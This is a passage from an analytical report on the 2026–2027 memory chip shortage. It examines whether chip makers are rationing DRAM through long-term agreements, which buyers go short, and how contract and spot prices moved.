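A buyer with money can fail to get memory only if chip makers sell some of their output for less than they could get and use something other than price to decide who receives it. In a simple market, the price would rise until enough buyers gave up to end the shortage, and everyone still willing to pay would get what they wanted. Chen's phrase would then be only a complaint about high prices.

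There were signs of this by July, when *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* (Han, 2026) warned of longer delivery times and fewer options as well as higher prices. If sellers were rationing memory by price alone, they would have no need to make customers wait.

### Why output can't rise quickly

A wafer takes roughly three months to go through a plant, so most of the DRAM that makers will sell in January 2027 was already in production in the autumn of 2026. New plants take years to build, and Herbst reports that Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects the next ones to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028.

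Chip makers' unsold stock would normally cover a shortfall. When spot prices jumped in July 2019, they had enough for three to five months. In March 2026, the module maker Adata told the Taipei Times (2026) that NAND flash makers were down to three to five weeks of stock. TrendForce described suppliers' stocks as historically low in September, according to *記憶體太貴逼AI業者省著用！DeepSeek把HBM需求砍至1/4 產業掀起「省記憶體革命」* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese financial weekly 理財周刊.

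Over a few months, one customer can get much more memory only if another gets less. A customer could bid more for the other's chips, but would get them only if the seller were free to accept the bid.

### Long-term agreements in practice

A buyer with money can fail to get memory because makers have already committed much of their output to other customers. SK Hynix said in October that long-term agreements already covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and 理財周刊 puts the number of customers in those agreements at about ten. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) collects figures for other makers from their latest earnings reports and calls.

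| Maker | Share under long-term agreements | Customers or agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 60–70% of capacity (planned) | 5 customers signed, 5 more in final talks |
| SK Hynix | More than half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | About 10 customers |
| Micron | 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND flash | 16 agreements |
| SanDisk | 50% of bits in 2027, 67% in 2028 | Not stated |
| Kioxia | 50% of volume in 2028 (target) | Not stated |

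Burke and colleagues conclude that all the major makers now give 50–70% of their output to their 5 to 16 largest customers. This claim is too strong for Micron, which expects agreements to bring in half or more of its revenue but had not completed them all. If 65% of Samsung's DRAM and 50% of SK Hynix's is under agreement, then about 43% of the world's DRAM is, weighting the big three by their shares of DRAM revenue. The total would be about 49% if Micron reached half.

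Joseph Chen's DIGITIMES article *Samsung* (2026) describes Samsung's agreements as binding. Suppose a cloud provider has reserved a million server modules for early 2027 and a module maker offers twice the price for the same chips. To accept, the chip maker would have to break a contract with one of its largest customers and risk losing years of that customer's orders.

Chip makers have their own reasons for signing long-term agreements. Samsung told investors that swings in demand for consumer products had repeatedly caused booms and slumps, and that more long-term orders should make its business steadier. JP Morgan, quoted by Burke and colleagues, warns that the agreements leave makers much less able to respond to demand from consumer goods.

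### How makers divide the rest

The other half of the output isn't on open sale either. Han (2026) reports in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that makers had finished much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity by early August. 快科技's *2027年DRAM大缺货！存储原厂突发“友善通知* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, adds that the big three makers had allocated all their DRAM and HBM for 2027, some of it to small and medium-sized buyers.

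Most customers ended up with 60–70% of what they had first requested, according to the same article, which cites media reports from the supply chain. The figure needs some caution because the article claims in the same sentence that none of the three makers plans any new production lines, while 财联社's *又一家大厂警告！宇瞻科技CEO称明年全球DRAM供应量将下降70%* (2026) lists plants that Samsung and SK Hynix intend to open in 2027.

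Customers without long-term agreements may also learn very late how much memory they will get. The chairman of MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and components, said in June that chip makers were telling the company month by month how much it could have, according to TechNews' *微星徐祥：記憶體供貨能見度僅一個月，PC 漲價效應第三季見真章* (2026). MSI was struggling to quote prices to business customers. Samsung's largest customers, by contrast, have five-year agreements.

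Even Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, seems to have received less memory than it wanted. TrendForce reported in June that Nvidia had halved the low-power DRAM on each module of its next Vera Rubin Superchip, which combines CPUs and AI processors. According to a summary by GMT8 Press (2026), TrendForce attributed the cut to Nvidia's preliminary allocation for 2027 being too small, and said its overall demand for memory had not fallen. The explanation is TrendForce's, not Nvidia's, but if it is right, it is better evidence of rationing than any complaint from a module maker, because Nvidia could have paid more.

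### Who loses 30% to 50% of their supply?

*Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that Gerry Chen said in mid-September that module makers had recently received notices from chip makers. 快科技, which drew on DIGITIMES, calls them "friendly notices" and says they warned of sharply lower shipments in 2027. 快科技 doesn't name the chip makers or give the size of the cut. Chen expected very few chips to be available in the first half of 2027 and said Team Group would have to choose which customers to supply. Chen's November warning at least partly passed on what suppliers had already told the company.

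In July, the chief executive of Apacer, another Taiwanese module maker, said that chip supply to module makers could fall by more than 70% in 2027, according to Uko's *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* (2026). The company explained that the big three were putting nearly all their new capacity into HBM, server DDR5 and low-power DRAM, according to 东方财富网's *AI挤占DRAM颗粒供应 又一模组厂预警“无货可卖”风险* (2026). 财联社 reported Apacer's warning as a forecast that the world's supply of conventional DRAM would fall by 70%. Yet the same article cites a report that expects the supply of memory other than HBM to grow by 15% a year in 2027 and 2028, against demand growth of 22%.

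In October, industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for the next two to three quarters, according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026). This figure can't refer to their total output, because HBM and server modules take about 51% of all DRAM bits. If output fell by 40% and servers received as much as before, everyone else would get 82% less. If it fell by 50%, there wouldn't be enough even for the servers, whose supply TrendForce expected to grow in 2027.

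The cut almost certainly applies to customers without long-term agreements, especially module makers. It would last until about mid-2027, when Chen also expected the worst to end. Han had quoted Chen on the notices six weeks earlier, so the industry sources may include people at Team Group or similar companies. The October report is therefore weak independent support for what Chen said in November.

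A cut this large can happen without a large worldwide shortage. In June the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that DRAM supply would fall short of demand by 5.0% in 2026, 5.9% in 2027 and 3.9% in 2028, 快科技 reports. How much a buyer loses depends on how many other buyers share the shortfall. The table sets world demand in 2027 at 100 units and supply at 94.1, and gives servers 60 units, in line with the Nikkei forecast.

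| Who bears the shortage | Their demand | What they receive | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers equally | 100 | 94.1 | 6% |
| Everyone except servers | 40 | 34.1 | 15% |
| Only the last buyers in the queue | 10 | 4.1 | 59% |

The 10 units in the last row are an illustration. However, DRAMeXchange's older estimate that 5–10% of output reaches the spot market, mainly for module makers, suggests a group of about that size. If chip makers protect everyone else, these buyers can lose more than half of their supply when the market is only 6% short.

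### What the missing chips cost

Team Group's contracts cover only part of what it needs, and it pays 30% to 50% more for the rest on the spot market. Chip makers may base each customer's allocation on past purchases, which would leave a fast-growing company short even if nobody cut its supply.

A module maker that needs 1,000 DDR5 chips might get 600 at the contract price of $48 and buy the other 400 at a 40% premium, or $67.20 each.

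- Contract chips: 600 × $48 = $28,800
- Spot chips: 400 × $67.20 = $26,880
- Total: $55,680, or about $55.70 per chip

The company pays an average of 16% above the contract price, so the 16 chips in a 32-gigabyte module cost about $891 instead of $768. The average price per chip would be $53.76 with a 30% premium and $57.60 with a 50% premium.

The average can mislead a company that is deciding whether to accept one more order. Once it has used up its contract chips, the next module needs 16 spot chips, which cost $1,075. If customers pay $950 per module, the company earns money on each module built from contract chips and loses at least $125 on each one built from spot chips. It does better to refuse the extra order, so the customer hears that there is no stock even though the chips are for sale.

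Retail prices suggest that this was a real problem in September. Burke and colleagues found that the price of a 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit had risen from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400 in a year. The 32 chips in such a kit would cost $1,536 at $48 each. Shops were probably selling modules made from chips bought earlier at lower prices, and a module maker paying September's prices could not have made the same modules at a profit.

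The spot premium is also evidence that chip makers are rationing. If the contract price were high enough to bring orders down to the level of output, few companies would pay 40% more on the spot market. Part of the premium pays for immediate delivery, so it doesn't measure exactly how far the contract price is below the level that would end the shortage. The spot market also doesn't add any chips, so when Team Group buys there, another spot buyer has to find other chips or do without.

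### Why don't chip makers charge more?

Memory makers already charge far more than they did a year ago. Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 85% in the quarter to 28 May 2026, up from 38% a year earlier, according to Yicai's *Micron's Strong Results Send Chinese Memory Chip Stocks to Record Highs*. Micron expected about 86% in the following quarter. A chip that costs $10 to make sells for about $16 at a 38% margin and about $67 at 85%. Nanya, which doesn't have the big three's large HBM business, reached a gross margin of 79.5% in the second quarter.

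Prices at this level have pushed many buyers out, so a good part of the adjustment to the shortage has come from price. TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reported that TrendForce still found DRAM extremely short in July, even though demand from consumer products had weakened. By September, according to 理財周刊, PC and phone makers were fitting less memory in their products, some server buyers were choosing smaller modules, and buyers were close to the limit of what they could pay.

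High margins don't explain why memory makers would stop raising prices. If costs and sales volume stayed the same, raising prices another 10% would increase Micron's gross profit by about 12%. Something else must be keeping prices below the level at which rationing would be unnecessary.

The clearest reason a buyer with money can fail to get memory is that nearly half of the volume customers buy has a price ceiling. The makers accepted these ceilings in return for orders that will continue after the shortage. Ordinary contract prices can also lag behind demand. If demand jumps between two price resets, the maker has to ration supply until the next one. This lag could explain a few difficult weeks, but hardly a shortage of a year or more.

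Makers also have to think about the next glut, when they will need the same customers. A phone maker that feels exploited in 2027 may move its orders to CXMT in 2029, or design phones that need less memory. AI developers can also reduce their memory use. In September the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that needs only a quarter as much HBM as its predecessor, 理財周刊 reports, and such savings remain after memory gets cheaper. The chairman of Winbond has warned against letting prices and profits rise too far, according to DIGITIMES, though the average selling price of Winbond's own memory roughly doubled in the second quarter alone.

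In October Han reported that price growth had slowed sharply while shortages were getting worse. In a simple market prices should rise faster as supply tightens, so this combination fits a market where ceilings and caution hold prices back. Price growth would also slow if buyers had reached the limit of what they could pay, but they should then have ordered less, which would have eased the shortage.

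Selling every chip to the highest bidder would do little to help a company like Team Group. Cloud providers would outbid the makers of gaming memory, and the price would rise until gamers and small PC builders stopped buying. Chip makers would turn fewer customers away, but only because more of them could no longer afford the chips.

### Buyers who order twice

A buyer who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to order more than it needs, or to place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later. Suppose ten companies each need 100 chips and the makers can supply 900. If each company orders 100, each gets 90 and the shortage is 10%. Now suppose each company expects to receive 60% of its order, so it asks for 167 chips to get the 100 it needs. Orders rise to 1,670, and the makers can fill only 54% of them. Each company still gets 90 chips, but the shortage now appears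 to be 46%. In the next round, the companies expect to receive 54% of their orders, so each asks for 185 chips.

The makers know that customers do this, which gives them another reason to allocate by customer rather than order size. The practice also makes the reported 60–70% an unreliable measure of the real shortage. If all customers had received 65% of their requests, and Goldman's estimate for 2027 is right, requests would have exceeded real demand by about 45%. That is an upper limit, since the largest customers probably received more than 65%. No published figure shows how many orders are duplicates.

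Stockpiling takes chips off the market, whereas duplicate orders use no chips and can vanish within weeks once supply improves. Han and Li, in *Memory panic buying grips tech industry as shortage extends to 2027*, reported panic purchases in the fourth quarter of 2025, with the PC makers Asus and MSI building up stocks. Apacer had accumulated $383 million worth of memory by July 2026 and raised another $124 million to secure more, according to Uko. Companies that stockpile will need to buy less later, as will the cloud providers that ordered servers early.

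Duplicate orders are risky under binding long-term agreements because the customer may have to take everything it ordered. They are therefore probably most common among buyers without such agreements. Most module makers and their customers are in this group, so their unfilled orders are a poor guide to the size of the global memory shortage.

### Is the phrase literally true?

Team Group's warning can be literally true for a buyer dealing directly with a chip maker. A module maker that wants twice its allocation for February 2027 can offer 50% more and still get no extra chips, because the chip maker has promised them to someone else. Team Group's own customers may face the same problem. The company gives priority to long-term customers in the industrial, automotive and gaming markets, according to DIGITIMES's *Memory shortage gives Team Group room to favor long-term customers*, so it could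 refuse a new customer at any price.

A buyer may also be unable to find one particular product while similar memory is still for sale. Burke and colleagues bought 128 gigabytes of a particular server-grade memory in 2024 for $1,060. By September 2026 they could no longer find it, but a third-party seller had something similar for $6,800. Someone replacing a broken module in a business server might well pay that, but for most people who build PCs at home, memory at that price is little different from memory that is unavailable.

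For Team Group as a buyer, the phrase is mostly rhetoric. If the company had spent its entire revenue for the third quarter of 2026 on chips at $48 each, it would have bought about 2.2 million a month. If 5–10% of the world's DRAM still reaches the spot market, that market receives the equivalent of 110 to 220 million 16-gigabit chips a month. The share may be much lower in a shortage, and not every chip is of the right type, but even a tenth of that amount would be several times what Team Group could use. However, the company may not find chips at a price its customers will cover.

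A large device maker without a long-term agreement could be in a worse position. A million laptops with 16 gigabytes each need 8 million chips. If the spot market had shrunk to a tenth of the estimate, the laptop maker would have to buy between a third and three quarters of the chips on sale that month. The price would rise steeply with every purchase, and the company probably could not build some of the laptops, whatever it was willing to pay.

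## Which buyers are going short?

Module makers and the small companies that depend on them are the buyers most likely to go without memory at any price. Cloud providers appear to get most of what they want, and phone and PC makers have so far suffered more from the cost of memory than from a lack of it. Only a lack of memory supports Chen's warning, whereas a phone maker that drops a $90 model because customers won't pay $150 for it has lost sales to high prices.

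The ranking below follows mainly from how each group buys, and the evidence gets thinner towards the bottom.

| Rank | Buyers | How they get memory | Main problem so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud providers | Agreements of three to five years | Cost |
| 2 | Makers of AI processors and servers | Direct purchases, or through the cloud providers they build for | Cost, and at least one small allocation |
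| 3 | Apple and Samsung | Supply secured early | Customers put off by higher prices |
| 4 | Other phone makers and PC brands | Direct purchases, often with little notice of quantities | Cost, and some missing supply |
| 5 | Module makers | Contracts, topped up on the spot market | Missing supply |
| 6 | Small device makers, factories and people who build their own PCs | Module makers, distributors and shops | Cost, and products that disappear from sale |

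### Cloud providers and AI server makers

The research firm IDC estimates that multi-year agreements and fixed orders for AI take about half of the available DRAM and NAND flash capacity, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). Some data centre operators have secured memory and other chips before they have the electricity or buildings to use them, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Counterpoint figures in Global Times' *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026) show that data centre drives took 48% of all NAND flash bits shipped in the second quarter of 2026. KGI had expected servers to take 40% over the year.

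Companies that assemble AI servers are less comfortable. C.C. Leung, president of the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta, warned in December 2025 that memory shortages and rising costs could become the biggest risk to the AI hardware market in 2026, according to Liu's *Tech Forum 2026*. The longer delivery times that Han warned of in July could affect servers too.

Shares in the server makers Wiwynn and Wistron fell by more than 5% on the morning of 8 September, and Quanta's fell by more than 4%, as investors feared that memory costs would reduce the companies' profit margins. Newtalk's *記憶體漲價缺貨難解、產業「兩樣情」* (2026), which reported the falls, adds that recent share sales also weighed on the sector. Assemblers are vulnerable because they earn little on each machine. If a server's parts cost $100, including $30 of memory, and the assembler sells it for $105, a 10% rise in memory prices that the assembler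 can't pass on cuts its profit from $5 to $2.

The same article cites the South Korean broker KB Securities, which put chip inventories at Samsung and SK Hynix at less than ten days. A server maker that misses a delivery therefore can't count on a replacement from stock. But the only strong case of missing chips this high in the ranking is still Nvidia's, if TrendForce is right that Nvidia kept its next module but halved the low-power DRAM on it because of a small allocation.

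### Phone makers

IDC has revised its forecast of 2026 phone shipments four times. In November 2025 it expected a fall of only 0.9%, according to Developing Telecoms' *IDC* (2026). The revisions appeared in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026), a May forecast (IDC, 2026), and updates in August and December.

| Date of forecast | Change in 2026 | Change in 2027 |
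|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | – |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | – |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | About −3% (implied by later revision) |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% |

The 16.7% drop in smartphone shipments that Herbst quoted alongside Chen's warning is a forecast from 26 August. In *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) wrote that memory costs had risen by more than 300% in a year and that phone makers were running out of ways to absorb the increase. Makers were dropping cheap models and passing more of the cost on to customers, and IDC expected shipments to fall by 27.2% in the second half of the year.

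The fall in third-quarter shipments turned out slightly smaller, at 22%. On 2 December IDC raised its estimate for 2026 to 1.09 billion phones and cut its estimate for 2027 to 953 million, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). That is about 34 million more phones in 2026 and 72 million fewer in 2027 than IDC expected in August. Makers have probably brought some production forward. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) noted in October that some had raised their production plans despite slow sales, because they expected components to be harder to get in 2027.

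The expected fall in phone shipments is in cheap models. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. That drop of 353 million is larger than the 314 million drop in the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise by about 5%. Some of these will be models that used to sell for less than $200.

This pattern suggests that cost is the main problem, but it doesn't prove that chips were available, because a company with too few would also put them in its most profitable phones first. Still, cost alone could explain the loss. In the cheapest phones, memory now makes up more than 65% of the cost of parts, according to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026), after its cost rose nearly 300% in a year. If the parts of such a phone cost $100 today, including $65 of memory, that memory cost about $16 a year earlier and all the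 parts about $51. Few people shopping for a $90 phone can afford to cover a doubling of its costs.

Access to supply matters too. In the second quarter Samsung shipped 8% more phones than a year earlier and Apple 15% more, while Xiaomi shipped 26% fewer, Oppo 17% fewer and Vivo 20% fewer. Francisco Jeronimo of IDC said the leaders succeeded because they secured supply early and because memory is a smaller share of their phones' production cost. IDC doesn't separate the two effects. Huawei's result favours price as the explanation, since it shipped 20% more phones by keeping its prices steady in China while Android rivals raised theirs.

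### Apple's reported order cut

Apple's October order cut is a case of weak demand. Nikkei Asia reported on 9 October that Apple had cut that month's component orders for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max by at least 15% from its original request, according to Tronco's *A $100 price hike may be all it takes to scare off* (2026). One executive put the cut at 15–20%. The phones start at $1,199 and $1,299, each $100 more than the model it replaced, and suppliers blamed the price. None of the sources quoted blamed a lack of memory, though that could also lead Apple to order fewer of the other parts.

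Herbst cites the cut as an example of the shortage squeezing device makers, but the example is weak. Apple has not confirmed the cut, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to AsiaOne's *Apple cuts iPhone 18 Pro orders due to soft demand* (2026). Apple also launched only expensive models in the autumn and held back the standard iPhone 18, reportedly until spring 2027, which may have reduced demand for components. Suppliers told Nikkei that the launch schedule didn't explain all of the weakness.

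Judging by IDC's forecasts, the cut was too small to change Apple's year much. IDC's August forecast implied about 249 million iPhones in 2026. Its December forecast, made almost two months after Nikkei's report, implies about 254 million.

### PC makers

IDC expects PC makers to ship 255 million machines in 2026, 13.9% fewer than in 2025, and 227 million in 2027, another 11.2% fewer. TechSpot notes that the 2027 figure would be the lowest since 2005. IDC had previously predicted smaller falls, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026).

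Third-quarter PC shipments fell by 20.1% to 62.7 million. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) blamed supply constraints, high prices and the large stocks that PC makers and dealers had built up earlier in the year to get ahead of price rises. Dealers now feared they had too many PCs. That fits poorly with a market where money can't buy goods, although a manufacturer may be short of chips for next year's models while shops are still selling this year's. Acer has also disputed that memory is generally short.

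Consumers can still find bargains from those stocks. Gangwar reports that IDC pointed to holiday offers of laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500. The eight chips needed for 16 gigabytes would cost $384 at September's contract price of $48 each. A manufacturer could hardly sell such a laptop at that price with newly bought chips, so the offers probably depend on memory bought earlier and will end when it runs out. IDC expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027.

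### Module makers and the buyers behind them

The evidence of a chip shortage is strongest for module makers. Team Group's contracts don't supply enough chips, and both Chen and the head of Apacer have warned of much smaller deliveries in 2027. Module makers sell the memory itself, so they can't respond by putting less of it in each product, as a phone maker would.

The shortage may be lasting for factories that still depend on DDR4. Apacer's chief executive, Chia-Kun Chang, said in June that the big three's shift of production away from DDR4 was irreversible, according to *Apacer targets industrial memory demand as DDR4 shortages drive profits through 2027* (Han, 2026). High prices had already made customers cautious.

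Small device makers depend on distributors and module makers, which serve their long-term customers first. People who build their own PCs come last, but each needs only one or two modules. They can usually find something if they accept a high price, a smaller capacity or used memory. A company that has designed a product around one type of chip has fewer alternatives.

### Why factories rarely have to stop

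None of the cases above involves a factory that stopped because its owner was willing to pay for memory but couldn't get enough, which would be the clearest evidence for the warning. IDC lists supply constraints among the causes of the fall in PC shipments, but doesn't name a manufacturer that halted production or delayed a model because of them.

A company can lose a large part of its memory supply without stopping production. Suppose a phone maker plans a million phones with 12 gigabytes each and receives 30% less memory than it ordered. It has 8.4 million gigabytes instead of 12 million, so it can still build a million phones if it gives customers a worse phone with 8 gigabytes. It could also build 700,000 phones with the full 12 gigabytes and raise the price. In published figures, the smaller output would look much like a fall in demand.

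Chen's warning can be true even if no factory stops, because a buyer who receives only part of an order is also going short. But chip makers turn customers down in private, and shipment figures can't show how much of the fall in phone and PC shipments comes from these refusals.

### How lost sales limit the shortage

When customers refuse to pay more for a phone, its maker needs less memory, and chip makers can sell that memory to other buyers. This limits how severe the shortage can become. The effect depends on how many sales high prices have prevented, because a phone that its maker couldn't build for lack of chips frees no memory.

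A rough estimate is possible if price explains the whole fall that IDC expects between 2026 and 2027. The lost phones are mostly cheap, so the estimate assumes 4 gigabytes of DRAM in each, and 16 gigabytes in each PC.

- Phones: 137 million × 4 gigabytes = 548 million gigabytes
- PCs: 28 million × 16 gigabytes = 448 million gigabytes
- Total: 996 million gigabytes, or about 8 billion gigabits

The world's plants make that much DRAM in about a week, so the saving is roughly 2% of a year's output. Goldman Sachs expected supply to fall 5.9% short of demand in 2027, and the saving would close about a third of that gap. The forecast probably includes little of this saving, because Goldman made it in June, when IDC still expected phone shipments to fall by only 1.1% in 2027.

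Device makers could also save DRAM by putting less in each device. Removing one gigabyte from each of the 953 million phones IDC expects in 2027 would free nearly as much as the drop in phone and PC shipments combined.

IDC reported that memory costs for phone makers rose by a low double-digit percentage in the third quarter, after increases of roughly 50% to 100% in earlier quarters. Phone and PC shipments both fell by more than a fifth that quarter. Weaker demand may well have slowed the price rises, but IDC doesn't make that connection. Price ceilings in long-term agreements would also have slowed them.

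Module makers may get little of the freed memory, because servers get priority. TrendForce expected HBM and server DRAM to grow 27% in 2027, which would take an amount equal to about 14% of all the DRAM made in 2026. The phones and PCs that won't be made would free only about a seventh as much.

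## Are prices still rising, and is every kind of memory scarce?

At the start of December 2026, DRAM contract prices were still rising slowly, and some NAND flash was getting cheaper. Spot prices of both were falling. Server DRAM was still scarce, but the evidence of shortages in other kinds of memory was mixed.

| Product | Contract price | Spot price |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 chip, 16 gigabits | $8.70 in October 2025, $48 in September 2026 | $60.33 on 27 November 2026 |
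| DDR4 chip, 8 gigabits | $26 in September 2026, $27.50 in October, $28 in November | $42.71 on 27 November 2026 |
| MLC NAND flash chip, 128 gigabits | $2.18 in January 2025, $30.61 in September and October 2026, $28.20 in November | – |
| NAND flash on an uncut wafer, per 512 gigabits | – | $13.79 on 23 November 2026 |

The DDR5 contract prices come from Chen. DRAMeXchange compiled the other prices, which appear in 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026), Ehsan's *Is the Memory Chip Boom Over?* (2026) and 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026).

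### Did DDR5 really become 5.5 times as expensive?

Chen's two prices are 11 months apart, and the second is 5.5 times the first. The September price of $48 for 16 gigabits works out to $3 per gigabit. That is close to the DDR4 price DRAMeXchange reported for that month, which was $26 for 8 gigabits, or $3.25 per gigabit.

The size of the increase is harder to check, because TrendForce's quarterly figures are for server modules and start at the end of 2025. Compounded, they show prices reaching about 3.5 times their starting level by the third quarter of 2026. If Chen's chip followed the same path, it would have cost about $13.70 at the end of 2025, after rising 57% in the last months of that year. That is steep, but TrendForce put the next quarter's rise at more than 90%.

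Shop prices point the same way. The 64-gigabyte kit that Burke and colleagues followed became 5.4 to 5.8 times as expensive in a year.

The average price of DRAM rose less than the price of a DDR5 chip for PCs, probably because HBM is priced yearly and long-term agreements have price ceilings. Counterpoint's figures in TechRadar put DRAM revenue in the third quarter at 4.7 times its level a year earlier. Shipments grew about 4% in the latest quarter, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier if shipments had been flat in the quarters before, and lower if they had grown. 이데일리's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) reported on 2 December that, by Nikkei's figures, DRAM cost more than twice as much as at the end of 2025 and was at a record price for the tenth month in a row.

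Chen's figures are probably right for the chip he named. But they overstate what happened to DRAM prices in general, and overstate even more what a cloud provider with a price ceiling had to pay.

### Why a memory kit costs less than its chips

A 32-gigabyte set of DDR5 needs 16 of these chips. Together they cost $139 at the October 2025 price, $768 at the September 2026 price and $965 at the late November spot price.

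Yet such a kit sold for about $675 on average in the United States, and its price was still rising, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). The source is a small technology site, but its figure agrees with that of Burke and colleagues, whose 64-gigabyte kit cost $650 to $700 per 32 gigabytes in September. In Germany, the cheapest 32-gigabyte DDR5 cost about €490 in December, or about €412 before the 19% value-added tax, according to *RAM-Preise* (Jakobi, 2026). The German figure is also compatible with $675, because it is a lowest price rather than an average.

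The average American buyer was therefore paying $93 less than the contract price of the chips alone. The circuit board, assembly, shipping and the shop's margin should have made the kit more expensive than its chips.

As in September, most of the gap probably comes from the age of the chips. If everything other than chips takes 15% of the retail price, the chips in a $675 kit cost no more than $574, or about $36 each. TrendForce's server prices imply that Chen's chip cost about $27 in the first quarter of 2026 and $42 in the second, so the average kit on sale in late November would contain chips bought in the spring. The same thing had happened a year earlier, when the 64-gigabyte kit cost $240 and its 32 chips would have cost $278 at Chen's October price.

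Some kits also contain cheaper chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can build modules from their own chips, and a large module maker such as Kingston may pay less for chips than Team Group does. Chinese chips may also cost less than Korean or American ones.

The chips in the $675 kit are worth $965 at spot prices, so a dealer could in theory profit by buying kits in a shop, removing the chips and selling them. There is some precedent, since module makers bought used chips from server boards in 2024. If nobody is doing this on a large scale, the most likely reason is that only a few chips sell at $60, and a dealer with a million of them would have to accept much less.

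Shop prices may keep rising after chip prices stop. If a module maker replaces its old stock with $48 chips and everything else still makes up 15% of the kit's price, the kit has to sell for about $900, a third more than in late November. Shoppers could easily take that increase as a sign of a worsening shortage. If too few customers will pay $900, module makers will build fewer kits.

### Why DRAM prices slowed while supply stayed tight

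The contract price of DDR4 rose by 5.8% in October and 1.8% in November. November's increase was the eighth in a row and took the price to a record, but it was much smaller than the 50% rise in July 2025, according to 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). At 1.8% a month, the price would still rise 24% in a year.

TrendForce expected this slowdown. At the beginning of October it forecast that ordinary DRAM would cost 10–15% more in the fourth quarter than in the third, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). On 1 December it still gave the same range, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). This forecast is consistent with the small monthly increases because it compares quarterly averages. If a price rises throughout the summer and then stays level from October, its fourth-quarter average is still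 well above its third-quarter average.

There are two explanations for why price growth slowed while the shortage worsened, as Han reported in October. One is that a price stops rising once enough buyers have given up. Suppose the makers have 100 chips to sell and customers want 110 at $48. The price rises until it reaches $55, when customers want only 100. The makers haven't produced any more chips, and the people who wanted the other ten still don't have them.

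Something like this seems to have happened with PC memory. 财联社 reported that some makers asked for price increases of 15–20% in fourth-quarter contract talks, but customers resisted and large deals stalled. TrendForce still expected PC DRAM prices to rise 13–18%. It also expected the South Korean makers to produce at least 20% less PC DRAM in 2027 as they moved capacity to server memory. When supply and demand shrink together, PC memory can stay scarce without its price rising much.

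The other explanation is the price ceilings in long-term agreements. TrendForce named these on 1 December, along with the limited budgets of PC and phone makers. Only the ceilings would make sellers turn customers away, as Chen warned. A buyer with a limited budget may find DDR5 too expensive at $55, but can still get it by paying that price.

Server DRAM does appear to be rationed. Early in the fourth quarter, some Chinese cloud providers cut 2027 server DRAM orders that fell outside their long-term agreements, and North American providers quickly took the chips, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. Customers were evidently waiting for any chips that became available.

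On the spot market, however, sellers were cutting prices to clear stock on 18 November, just over two weeks after Chen's call, while buyers waited for prices to fall further, as 서 (2026) reported in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*. A buyer with money could find chips there.

Spot prices also suggest that Team Group's position improved a little. Chen said on the call that the company was paying 30–50% above contract prices for extra chips. If the DDR5 contract price rose by 8–18% after September, it was between $52 and $57 in late November, and the spot price of $60.33 was only about 7–17% higher. That range is an estimate, and Team Group may pay more than the average spot price or buy other types of chip. But if buyers without enough contract chips were becoming more desperate, the premium should have grown rather than shrunk.

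None of this refutes the forecast, because Chen's worst period runs to June 2027 and the notices module makers received are about deliveries that year. Spot buyers may also have been using up stock, and they would have to return to the market when it ran out.

### Is DDR4 scarce or in surplus?

The first signs of a DDR4 surplus appeared among used parts. *China Memory Prices Show Early Signs of Easing* (Read, 2026) reports that by July, prices for second-hand 16-gigabyte DDR4 modules in Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen, had fallen more than 30% below their peak. DDR4 was the weakest kind of DRAM in the November spot market.

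DDR4 was still very expensive. At $42.71 for 8 gigabits, it cost $5.34 per gigabit on the spot market, 42% more than DDR5, which is newer and faster. It also cost 53% more on the spot market than on contract, whereas in a glut it would have cost less.

DDR4 seems to be changing from a very scarce product to an overpriced one. Dealers who bought it expecting further increases now have more than they can sell at the price they want. If they keep cutting prices, the spot price could fall by a third before reaching the contract price. Several months of falling quotes therefore wouldn't prove DDR4 had become plentiful.

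Whether DDR4 is scarce also depends on the kind a buyer needs. Someone repairing an old PC can use a second-hand module from Shenzhen. A factory that has tested its machines with one maker's chips may have to retest them before using another's, and the big three are abandoning DDR4. Apacer, which sells to such factories, can therefore be right about a lasting shortage while a PC maker sees discounts.

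### NAND flash is getting easier to buy

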